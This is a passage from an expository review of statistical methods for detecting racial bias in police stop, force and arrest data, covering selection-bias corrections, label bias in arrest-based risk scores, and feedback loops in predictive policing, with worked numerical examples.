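Two later notices fix details without changing the conclusion. *Erratum* (2020) lowers one figure in the text, for Hispanic people whom officers pushed against a wall, from eleven to nine times the uncorrected estimate. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 35% instead of 32% in a table comparing Black and white people. Rescaling the published result suggests that officers laid hands on at least 82 more people per 1,000 stops because they were Black, down from at least 87. The uncorrected estimate was 23.

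The choice of ρ matters much more, because the correction is proportional to it. Halving ρ would reduce the 39% to about 25%. The estimate from Gelman and colleagues comes from stops in the late 1990s, and Knox and colleagues consider it conservative because its arrest baseline may itself be biased. They are also reassured that two different methods gave such similar values, but one value is only a minimum and covers only stops for suspected weapons. If the assumptions hold, any ρ above zero means that the uncorrected figures are too low, so the direction of the correction is better supported than its size.

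### When records of stopped people are enough

The correction counts all force in a discriminatory stop as discriminatory, even if the officer would have used the same force on a white person they had stopped. This is appropriate for measuring the total effect of race on what happens to people, but not for measuring whether officers treat people differently after a stop.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend studies of this later stage. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. Studying only arrested people therefore need not distort an estimate of how race affects the prosecutor's decision.

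The estimate is valid under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would treat each person if they appeared to be Black, and how the prosecutor would treat them if they appeared to be white. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that every combination of features occurs in both groups. The effect is then an average of the differences within each combination, weighted by how common it is:

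effect = Σ (charge rate for Black people with x − charge rate for white people with x) · P(x)

Here x stands for the recorded features, and P(x) is their share of all arrests.

The condition can hold even when the data leave out some of the reasons police made the arrests. In a simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, both officers and prosecutors discriminated, and an unrecorded factor influenced the arrests. An analysis that included the officer's report and the person's criminal history still estimated the prosecutors' bias accurately, but leaving out the report made the estimate wrong.

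The jaywalking example shows both requirements. If the form records how serious the crime was, comparing only serious crimes gives the correct difference in force for those stops, 10 percentage points (40% minus 30%). If it doesn't, the analyst gets −5 points. For jaywalking, the records can't show whether officers would have used less force on white people, because they include no white jaywalkers.

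It is doubtful that the condition holds for police use of force. A researcher may be able to read the whole file a prosecutor works from, but an officer reacts to things that are never recorded on the form. Knox and colleagues object that an officer's suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both the stop and the force. Gaebler and colleagues also call force a difficult case, because the same officer makes both decisions and it is hard to imagine changing the person's apparent race in between. Their reply therefore supports research on prosecutors much more than research on force. The frisks studied by Jung and colleagues and by Pierson and colleagues are probably more like force, since the officer who makes the stop usually decides whether to frisk moments later.

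### Fair among people stopped, unfair in the city

People missing from the data also cause problems for a model that police use to choose whom to stop. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that if developers use only the records of earlier stops to adjust a model to treat racial groups equally, it can still treat them unequally in the target population, here the whole city.

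In this set-up, the training data contain outcomes only for people an earlier policy selected. The model scores each person by the estimated chance that a search would find no weapon, and police target everyone whose score is below a threshold. A developer can set a separate threshold for each racial group so that police target the same share of innocent people in every group. This satisfies equality of opportunity if innocence counts as the favourable outcome.

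Let F(records) be the share of a group's innocent people in the stop records whom the model targets, and F(city) the share of all the group's innocent people in the city. The adjustment makes F(records) equal for Black and white people. The gap that remains in the city is

F(city, Black) − F(city, white) = [F(records, white) − F(city, white)] − [F(records, Black) − F(city, Black)]

The gap is zero only if moving from the records to the city changes the rate by the same amount in both groups.

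Suppose 10% of innocent people of each race look suspicious based on the features the model uses. Police stop white people mainly when they look suspicious, but they also stop many ordinary-looking Black people. As a result, half of the innocent white people in the records look suspicious, compared with a fifth of the innocent Black people. A developer wants the model to target 20% of the innocent people in the records from each group. The model can do this by targeting all the suspicious-looking Black people and a random two-fifths of the suspicious-looking white people. Across the whole city, it would target 10% of innocent Black people but only 4% of innocent white people. The formula gives the same gap: (20 − 4) − (20 − 10) = 6 points.

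Police gave white people the benefit of the doubt unless they looked suspicious, which Kallus and Zhou call "disparate benefit of the doubt". The records therefore make innocent white people seem more suspicious than they are, and the developer compensates by setting a more lenient threshold for white people.

In the most extreme version of Kallus and Zhou's theory, innocent Black people in the records look less suspicious than innocent Black people in general, while the opposite is true for white people. They acknowledge that this may be too strong, since police who want to find weapons will tend to stop suspicious-looking people of every race. The gap can still arise if the shift is in the same direction for both races, as in the example, but larger for white people.

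The problem arises when police stop people of different races for different reasons or in different places. Unequal stop rates alone do not cause it. If police stopped a random 10% of Black people and a random 1% of white people, the innocent people in the records would be typical of their group, and the adjustment would work in the city too.

A model can also harm a different group from the one harmed in the past. In a test with credit card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and the adjusted models disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people.

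### The result for New York

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on New York stops for suspected weapon possession. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 indicators of the reasons for suspicion. They adjusted it once for equality of opportunity and once for equalized odds, which also requires the model to miss the same share of armed people in each group.

| | Innocent people targeted (equality of opportunity) | Innocent people targeted (equalized odds) | Armed people missed (equalized odds) |
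|---|---|---|---|
| Stop records, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City, white | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City, other | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| City, white Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |

With the first adjustment, the model would target innocent white Hispanic people almost twice as often as innocent non-Hispanic white people. Equalized odds narrows that difference, but the model would then miss armed white people more often than armed people in any other group.

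Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom police did not stop, so they estimated the city figures by reweighting the stops. Each person in the records gets a weight:

w = share of city residents in that precinct and racial group / share of stops in that precinct and racial group

For each racial group, the estimated share of innocent people targeted in the city is

Σ w over innocent people the model targets / Σ w over all innocent people

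Suppose the records contain 1,000 innocent people from one group, 800 in one precinct and 200 in another. The model targets 40 of the 800 and 70 of the 200, or 11% of the total. If half of the group's residents live in each precinct, people in the first get a relative weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and people in the second get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted estimate for the city is (40 × 0.625 + 70 × 2.5) / (800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5) = 20%. In this invented example, the records understate the citywide error rate because police stop the group mostly in the precinct where the model targets a smaller share of innocent people.

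The population figures came from the Census Bureau's 2010 American Community Survey. Kallus and Zhou capped each weight at 10. The cap keeps a few stops from dominating the result, but it leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected where police stopped very few members of a group.

### What the reweighting assumes

Reweighting works only if the stop decision depends on the recorded variables and not on anything else related to carrying a weapon. Among people of the same race with the same recorded features, those police stopped must be as likely to be armed as those they did not stop. Statisticians call such data missing at random.

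An unmeasured confounder breaks this assumption, much as it can bias risk estimates based only on frisked people. Suppose 10,000 people have identical recorded features, but 1,000 of them keep touching their waistband, which the form doesn't record. Of those 1,000, 10% are armed, compared with 1% of the other 9,000, so the true rate is 1.9%. Officers stop 500 of the people touching their waistbands and 1,000 of the others, and find 50 + 10 = 60 weapons, a hit rate of 4%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because everyone has the same recorded features and so gets the same weight.

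If officers stopped white people only for touching their waistbands, the hit rate for white people would be 10%, so the error would be larger for them.

Kallus and Zhou defend the assumption by pointing out that officers can't see the outcome in advance and have to act on observable characteristics. That is true, but officers on the street can observe much more than the form records.

Census data give the number of people of each race in each precinct, but not how many of them would have given an officer a reason for suspicion. Kallus and Zhou therefore also assume that, within each precinct and racial group, residents have the same distribution of all other features as the people police stopped. This amounts to assuming that precinct and race account for the main bias in who gets stopped.

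This is hard to believe, since officers stopped people who seemed suspicious to them. The reweighted population has the city's mix of races and precincts, but it still consists only of people who seemed suspicious enough to stop. The model would probably target a much smaller share of ordinary residents in every group.

The assumption also rules out part of what the theory describes. If police in one precinct stop white people only on strong grounds and Black people on weak ones, the reweighting still treats the people stopped in both groups as typical of their neighbours. The New York table therefore shows how the geography of stops can make an adjusted model unfair, but not any further unfairness from the choice of whom to stop within a precinct. Goel and colleagues found signs that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence than white people in the same places, so the real gaps between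 the two groups could be larger than the table shows.

### Finding out who was there

Better data on the people whom police could have stopped would reduce the need for such assumptions. Huang and colleagues used mobile phone data for this purpose, to estimate how much more likely police are to use force against a Black person than a white person, starting from the moment an officer sees them. For people with the same recorded features in the same precinct, the ratio has three parts:

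risk ratio = (force rate in stops of Black people / force rate in stops of white people) × (Black people stopped / white people stopped) × (white people encountered / Black people encountered)

Police records provide the first two parts. In the jaywalking example, the ratio is (25%/30%) × (200/100) × (1,000/1,000) = 1.67, which matches the true rates of 5% and 3%. If officers had encountered twice as many Black people as white people, the same stop records would give a ratio of 0.83. An error in the last part can therefore reverse the conclusion.

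Earlier research took the last part from the census. Phone data can account for movement between precincts, but they do not show the race of the people present at a given hour or of a given age. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the racial mix of people encountered differs from that of people stopped by the same amount for every combination of recorded features. They test how sensitive their results are to this assumption.

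The printed formula for using the phone data also has a problem. It averages the racial make-up of the precincts that a precinct's residents visit, but the people present in a precinct depend on who comes in. The two can differ greatly in a business district with few residents and many commuters. If the analysis followed the printed formula, its benchmark does not measure the racial make-up of the people present in each precinct. Even a correct count would include people in offices and apartments, whom a patrol officer is unlikely to meet.

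Knox and colleagues propose a more direct method for traffic stops. Highway speed cameras already record passing cars, so researchers could take a random sample and link the licence plates to police records. They could then see which cars police stopped, and compare them with the others by the driver's apparent race, the car's speed and condition, and the weather. The total effect of race on force, for drivers in comparable situations, would be

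effect = force rate in stops × stop rate (minority drivers) − force rate in stops × stop rate (white drivers)

With the rates from the earlier example, this is 25% × 20% − 30% × 10% = 2 percentage points. This calculation requires no outside estimate of ρ. Some earlier studies used cameras to record drivers' race, but they did not link individual cars to what police did next. The method would be harder to use for pedestrians, because they have no licence plates and their behaviour is harder to code from video.

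If no such data exist, a developer can calculate a range for the error rate. Zhu and colleagues ask which variables influenced the selection and then consider every population consistent with the records. If precinct is the only such variable, the model's error rate for a group within a precinct is the same among residents as in the records. In the reweighting example, those rates were 5% and 35%, so the group's citywide rate must be between them, wherever its members live. If census figures show that half of them live in each precinct, the rate is exactly 20%.

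Their method, CRAB, trains a model so that even the largest possible difference between groups stays small. They report that, in tests on real and synthetic data, it produced fair models without any outside data and fair, highly accurate models with limited outside data. Accuracy matters because a model that targets nobody also treats every group equally.

The guarantee depends on knowing which variables drove the selection, but not on measuring them in the whole population. For stop records, precinct and race would be a reasonable start, but an officer's impression of the person also matters and is mostly unrecorded. A range computed without it could exclude the true value.

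## Should a model that predicts arrest be given the neighbourhood?

Adding the neighbourhood to the inputs of a model trained on arrests can make it worse at estimating offending. An arrest requires both an offence and police who find out about it, and the neighbourhood may affect the chance of getting caught even if it has no effect on offending. Adding location considerably improved predictions for New York's weapon stops, but there the label was whether a stop turned up a weapon, which is close to what the user wants to know.

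Label bias is a systematic difference between a proxy label, such as arrest, and the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when label bias makes an extra input harmful. Whether adding the neighbourhood does harm depends on how offending varies between neighbourhoods among people with the same record, which cannot be estimated from arrest data alone.

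### The same record in two neighbourhoods

Their causal graph has five variables: the neighbourhood, and a person's behaviour and arrests in each of two periods. The neighbourhood stands for the level of police enforcement, which affects arrests directly and may also affect behaviour. Behaviour affects arrests in the same period, and people who offended more in the first period tend to offend more in the second. The model learns to predict arrests in the second period from the neighbourhood and arrests in the first.

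Past arrests are a collider in this graph, because both the neighbourhood and past behaviour influence them. Among people with the same number of arrests, those from heavily policed neighbourhoods will tend to have offended less, because fewer offences led to the same record.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each. In both, 200 people commit ten offences a year and 800 commit one, and each person's rate stays the same every year. The chance that an offence leads to arrest is 5% in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other.

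| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested at least once in year 1 | 120 | 339 |
| Share of them who are frequent offenders | 67% | 53% |
| Share of them arrested again in year 2 | 28% | 57% |

A model given the neighbourhood predicts that people with an arrest are twice as likely to be rearrested if they live in the heavily policed area. That is correct for arrests, but it ranks the two groups in the wrong order for offending. Without the neighbourhood, the model would give everyone with an arrest the same 49% chance of rearrest, which would miss the real difference in offending between the groups but would not reverse it.

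### When another input makes predictions worse

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs the model already has and Z the input that a developer might add. Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z) are the best possible predictions of the proxy without and with Z, and E stands for an average. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

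The left side is the increase in squared error on the true outcome when the developer adds Z. The first two terms on the right measure how much Z improves the predictions of the proxy, so together they are never negative. They add to the error because an input that helps predict arrests also makes the predictions vary more. The last term measures whether the predictions move in the same direction as the true outcome among people with the same X. If they do not, adding Z increases the error.

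This leads to a rule for a single input, Z, that enters the prediction linearly. A developer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, its relations to the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, or if it has no relation to the true outcome.

The sign rule is sufficient but not necessary. For a linear input with a positive relation to arrests, the theorem implies that adding it reduces the squared error only if, given X, its covariance with offending is more than half its covariance with arrests. An input can therefore be positively related to offending and still increase the error, because the model gives it too much weight.

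A developer can calculate from the data how neighbourhood relates to arrest, but has to assume how it relates to offending. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for recognising a biased proxy label from a causal graph, but these criteria help only if the graph is correct.

None of this applies if arrests differ from offending only by random noise that is unrelated to the inputs. An extra input then never increases the error of the best predictor, as proved in the paper's supplement. The argument for dropping the neighbourhood therefore depends on the chance of arrest per offence varying between places.

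### The neighbourhood model in numbers

The supplement also gives the equations behind the causal graph. In each period,

behaviour = β · neighbourhood + personal factors

arrests = α · neighbourhood + γ · behaviour + chance

A fourth number, δ, is the covariance between a person's personal factors in the two periods. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and tried a range of values for β. The figures below are calculated from their equations with β = 0, where the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour.

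Among people with the same past arrests, the neighbourhood's covariance with future arrests is

α − α(α² + γ²δ) = 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.224 = +0.310

and its covariance with future behaviour is

−αγδ = −0.064

The signs are opposite, so under the rule the neighbourhood should be left out. The table compares the two models by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and by how well their predictions correlate with behaviour.

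| Inputs | RMSE on arrests | RMSE on behaviour | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.914 | 1.068 | 0.03 |

With the neighbourhood added, the model estimates behaviour less accurately than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an RMSE of 1. Adding it raises the squared error on behaviour by 0.162, of which 0.115 comes from the wider spread of the predictions and 0.047 from their moving in the wrong direction.

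In this example, knowing the neighbourhood would slightly help a model trained on behaviour itself. That model would give the neighbourhood a weight of −0.076, because the same record reflects fewer offences where policing is heavier. A model trained on arrests instead gives it a weight of +0.370.

As β grows, the neighbourhood's covariance with behaviour becomes positive at about 0.09, and the sign rule no longer applies. But leaving the neighbourhood out still gives a lower squared error until β reaches about 0.38, nearly as large as the neighbourhood's direct effect on arrests. If the user needs only to rank people, the neighbourhood starts to help at a lower β, about 0.28, because the spread of the predictions doesn't affect the ranking. These thresholds hold only for the chosen values of α, γ and δ.

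### A test with simulated offending

To move closer to real data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on actual rearrests, using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The first model used the person's age and number of past arrests, as many existing risk tools do. The second also took into account whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area.

The county has no record of who actually offended, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that each person offends again with probability

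P(offence) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ · (high-policing area)

The first three terms roughly match the pattern of actual rearrests. The researchers chose ρ, which sets how much the chance of offending differs between areas for people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of offending outside the high-policing areas. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

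The model without location ranked people by simulated offending more accurately when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. These results illustrate the theorem with realistic ages and arrest records, but do not show which model is better for that county, because nobody knows the true ρ. The researchers' definition of a high-policing area adds to the uncertainty. They counted any police district with a disproportionate number of arrests, which could also happen because more people offend there.

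The medical example is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, because the data include a direct measure of the outcome. Health systems had used predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, but sick people with poor access to care may spend little. A model using only current health found more patients with serious needs than one that also used past spending and demographics, however many places were available. It also selected more Black patients. The public data are a synthetic version of the original patient records, and the results don't show how large the effect would be for neighbourhoods and arrests.

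### How arrest rates vary by offence

Police usually have to discover drug offences themselves, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where they look. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. *Extra-Legal Contextual Factors, Judge Demographic Characteristics, and the Sentencing of Drug Crimes* (2026) cites research concluding that patterns of drug use cannot explain why minorities are overrepresented in drug cases. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues analysed national survey data in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) and found that, among people who reported committing drug offences or driving drunk, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

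Violent crimes are different because victims and witnesses often report them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often the offender was arrested and the average gap between white and Black offenders within states.

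| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, while the gaps for murder and rape were small. *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* (2025) states as a general fact that Black Americans are more likely to be arrested for the same offence. That may be right for drug offences, but these figures do not support it for violent crimes known to police.

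Much of the gap between Black and white offenders' arrest rates reflects differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black and 26% of offences led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black and 54% of offences led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures, with an arrest rate of 20% compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

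Police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had slightly more officers per resident but made fewer arrests per violent offence. This is the opposite of the pattern in the neighbourhood example, where arrests are more likely in places with more police. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

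For assault, the same record may therefore reflect more offending in Memphis than in Nashville. If offending is otherwise similar, a model trained on rearrests would again use location in the wrong direction, lowering its estimates for Memphis. The argument for dropping location still applies, but in this case the model would overstate the risk of people in Nashville.

The figures omit crimes that nobody reported, and some agencies may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest. The researchers also used a regression to try to isolate the effect of the offender's race, but the estimate's sign and size changed depending on which cases they included, so they drew no causal conclusion from it.

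Arrest can be a poor measure of offending even where racial gaps are small. Only about a quarter of known rapes led to an arrest, so a model trained on rearrests would greatly underestimate how often people commit rape again.

### What remains after dropping location

Leaving out the neighbourhood does not remove label bias, because a person's number of past arrests also depends on where police make arrests. Zilka and colleagues estimated how much this matters for four risk scores in use, none of which uses race. They calculated the scores for 10,000 people with court records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records. They then repeated the comparison for people with similar estimated offending.

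To estimate offending, the researchers divided each group's arrests for each type of offence by the group's arrest rate for that type, which they took from national surveys. If 5% of a group's drug offences lead to arrest, for example, 50 arrests imply 1,000 offences, of which 950 are missing from the records. A program then assigned the missing offences to members of the group at random, weighted towards those with more arrests.

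| Risk score | Black–white gap at equal arrests | Black–white gap at equal estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's full range. At the same level of estimated offending, Black people tended to have longer arrest records and so received higher scores. Comparing people with the same number of arrests hides most of this difference in scores.

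The larger gaps depend on offences the researchers simulated. They applied national arrest rates to a single county, and the results in the table assume that people with arrest records committed all of the estimated offences. Estimating that share from data gave slightly smaller gaps. The gap between Black and white people persisted under every setting they tried, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. The direction of the gaps is therefore more credible than their exact size, particularly for scores that give weight to drug arrests.

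### The case for keeping the neighbourhood

The best reason to keep the neighbourhood is that people with the same record may actually offend at different rates in different places. Poverty, local conflicts and opportunities for crime could all cause this, and dropping the neighbourhood would then lose useful information. The evidence on this is thin. *Pathways from Neighborhood Factors to Adult Criminality* (2026) followed people from age 16 to 29 and tested whether neighbourhood disadvantage might lead indirectly to crime. It found only one statistically significant indirect link, a small one between disadvantage and less non-violent crime. This gives slight support to a low value of β, but the study measured disadvantage rather than policing, and failing to find an effect does not show that there is none.

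A model should also use the neighbourhood when the user wants to predict arrest itself. For example, a county planning how many public defenders it will need should include it, because more arrests mean more cases, regardless of how much crime people commit.

Location can also help correct the label. If victim surveys or other outside data show how often offences lead to arrest in each area, a developer can use those rates to adjust the arrest counts. The data would then need to include the neighbourhood, but the model would not treat a higher local arrest rate as a sign of higher risk. This is probably the best use of location, but it requires local data on offending that few places have. National surveys, such as those used for Harris County, are a rough substitute.

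Location is a safer input for predicting weapons than for predicting arrest, but a developer should first check whether officers frisk less often in some precincts, since they would miss more weapons there.

### The case for dropping it

The case for dropping the neighbourhood is strongest for offences that police find mainly by looking for them. For these offences, the link between location and arrest is likely to be strong, and much of it may reflect where police patrol. In a segregated city, the neighbourhood also reveals much about a person's race, so the model can learn racial differences in arrest rates even if race is not an input.

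In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested this combination on seven data sets. They changed some favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group, removed some of its members from the training data, and varied how well the inputs revealed who belonged to the group. Wrong labels together with revealing inputs did more harm than underrepresentation. They measured the harm on unaltered data, but the unaltered COMPAS data still use rearrest as the true outcome, so the COMPAS results understate any label bias that was already there.

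A developer who drops the neighbourhood will usually see accuracy fall, because the model is tested on arrests as well as trained on them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a similar point about fairness constraints on COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that a model that becomes less accurate at predicting rearrest need not become less accurate at predicting crime, and could even predict violent crime better. They also say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so how much accuracy in predicting crime is lost, if any, remains unknown. Victims' reports provide a partial check for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues note that the racial make-up of offenders in these reports roughly matches that of people arrested.

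A defendant may also object to getting a higher score because of where other people were arrested, even if the score is accurate. This is a moral objection, separate from the sign rule and from the included-variable bias that can hide discrimination in a regression.

Some people object to predicting individual offending whatever inputs the model uses. In Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics discussed 13 uses of AI in small groups. All four groups that rated individual risk profiling called it unacceptable, and they objected to its premise more than to how well it worked. All three groups that rated crime hotspot mapping considered it a medium risk that would need rigorous checks. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme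 on racial disparities, so these ratings may not reflect wider opinion. Hotspot mapping cannot avoid label bias by dropping location, because its purpose is to predict where crime will occur.

### When predictions move the patrols

If a department sends officers where a model predicts crime, the predictions affect which offences police discover, and those discoveries become part of the next training set. Patrol intensity is then a hidden variable that changes in response to the model's predictions.

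Suppose two areas each have 100 offences a month and a department has ten officers. Each officer discovers two offences a month that nobody else would have reported. Because of past records, the department sends six officers to area A and four to area B, so they record 12 offences in A and 8 in B. If the department allocates officers in proportion to these records, the 60–40 split continues indefinitely and the data seem to justify it. If it instead sends eight officers to the area with more recorded crime and two to the other, they record 16 offences in A and 4 in B the next month.

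Reports from victims can weaken this feedback. If victims report another 40 offences in each area, the first month's records show 52 offences in A and 48 in B. If the police then allocate officers in proportion to recorded offences, A's share of officers falls to 52% and then approaches half. But if victims in B report only 20 offences, A's share settles at two-thirds, even though both areas have the same amount of crime.

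Simulations from the 2010s made this problem widely known. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a predictive policing algorithm to drug crime in Oakland and found that it would repeatedly send police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the feedback mathematically as draws from an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the department draws a ball and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. It returns the ball to the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls approaches 100%.

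One correction is to divide the offences discovered in each area by the number of officers there. In the example above, this gives two per officer in both areas, so the false difference disappears. Ensign and colleagues proposed similar corrections. Such corrections require a record of where officers patrolled, which New York's stop forms do not provide.

A more recent simulation had less uniform results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive policing algorithm, with two versions of ordinary hotspot mapping. PredPol treats each crime as temporarily raising the risk nearby, as an earthquake leads to aftershocks. The hotspot methods smooth past crimes into a map, one using the last month of records and the other using a longer history that starts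 with a year.

The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. On the first day, each algorithm assigned officers using all earlier recorded crimes. After that, it learned only of new crimes that the simulated officers detected or, in half of the scenarios, that someone reported. The chance of detecting a crime in a neighbourhood with k officers was

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

which is 50% with one officer and 75% with two. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the chance that someone reported a crime (0% or 40%) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults). They ran each of the eight resulting scenarios 20 times.

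PredPol had the highest average share of crimes detected in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers in Black and in white neighbourhoods. But its allocations often became more unequal over time. The table shows in how many scenarios each gap grew.

| Gap that grew during the simulation | PredPol | Hotspots, one month | Hotspots, longer history |
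|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in officers between all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Where a racial gap shrank, the algorithm was moving officers from the group of neighbourhoods that started with more of them to the other group. The gap might therefore have grown again in a longer simulation. By the last day, hotspot mapping with the longer history detected the most crimes in six of the eight scenarios, so PredPol's average advantage may not last either.

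The type of crime affected which neighbourhoods received more police. When PredPol used data on aggravated assaults alone, it increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods. When it used data on all crimes, it shifted officers towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, unlike in the Oakland simulation. Developers therefore cannot assume that feedback will always increase policing in the same communities.

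These results show how the algorithms might respond to Baltimore's records, but not whether those records are biased. The simulation treats every recorded crime as real and assumes there were no others. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which removes the imbalance that made the two-thirds split possible. A single officer detects half of a neighbourhood's crimes, which is surely too many and probably exaggerates the feedback. On the other hand, simulated patrols do not deter any crime, and officers do not become more suspicious in places the algorithm marks as risky.

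Evidence from deployments is limited. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2018 randomized trial of a similar algorithm in Los Angeles, which found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not test whether patrols would become more concentrated over time as the algorithm learned from its own results. A department could study this by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas and comparing what officers find there with the model's predictions.
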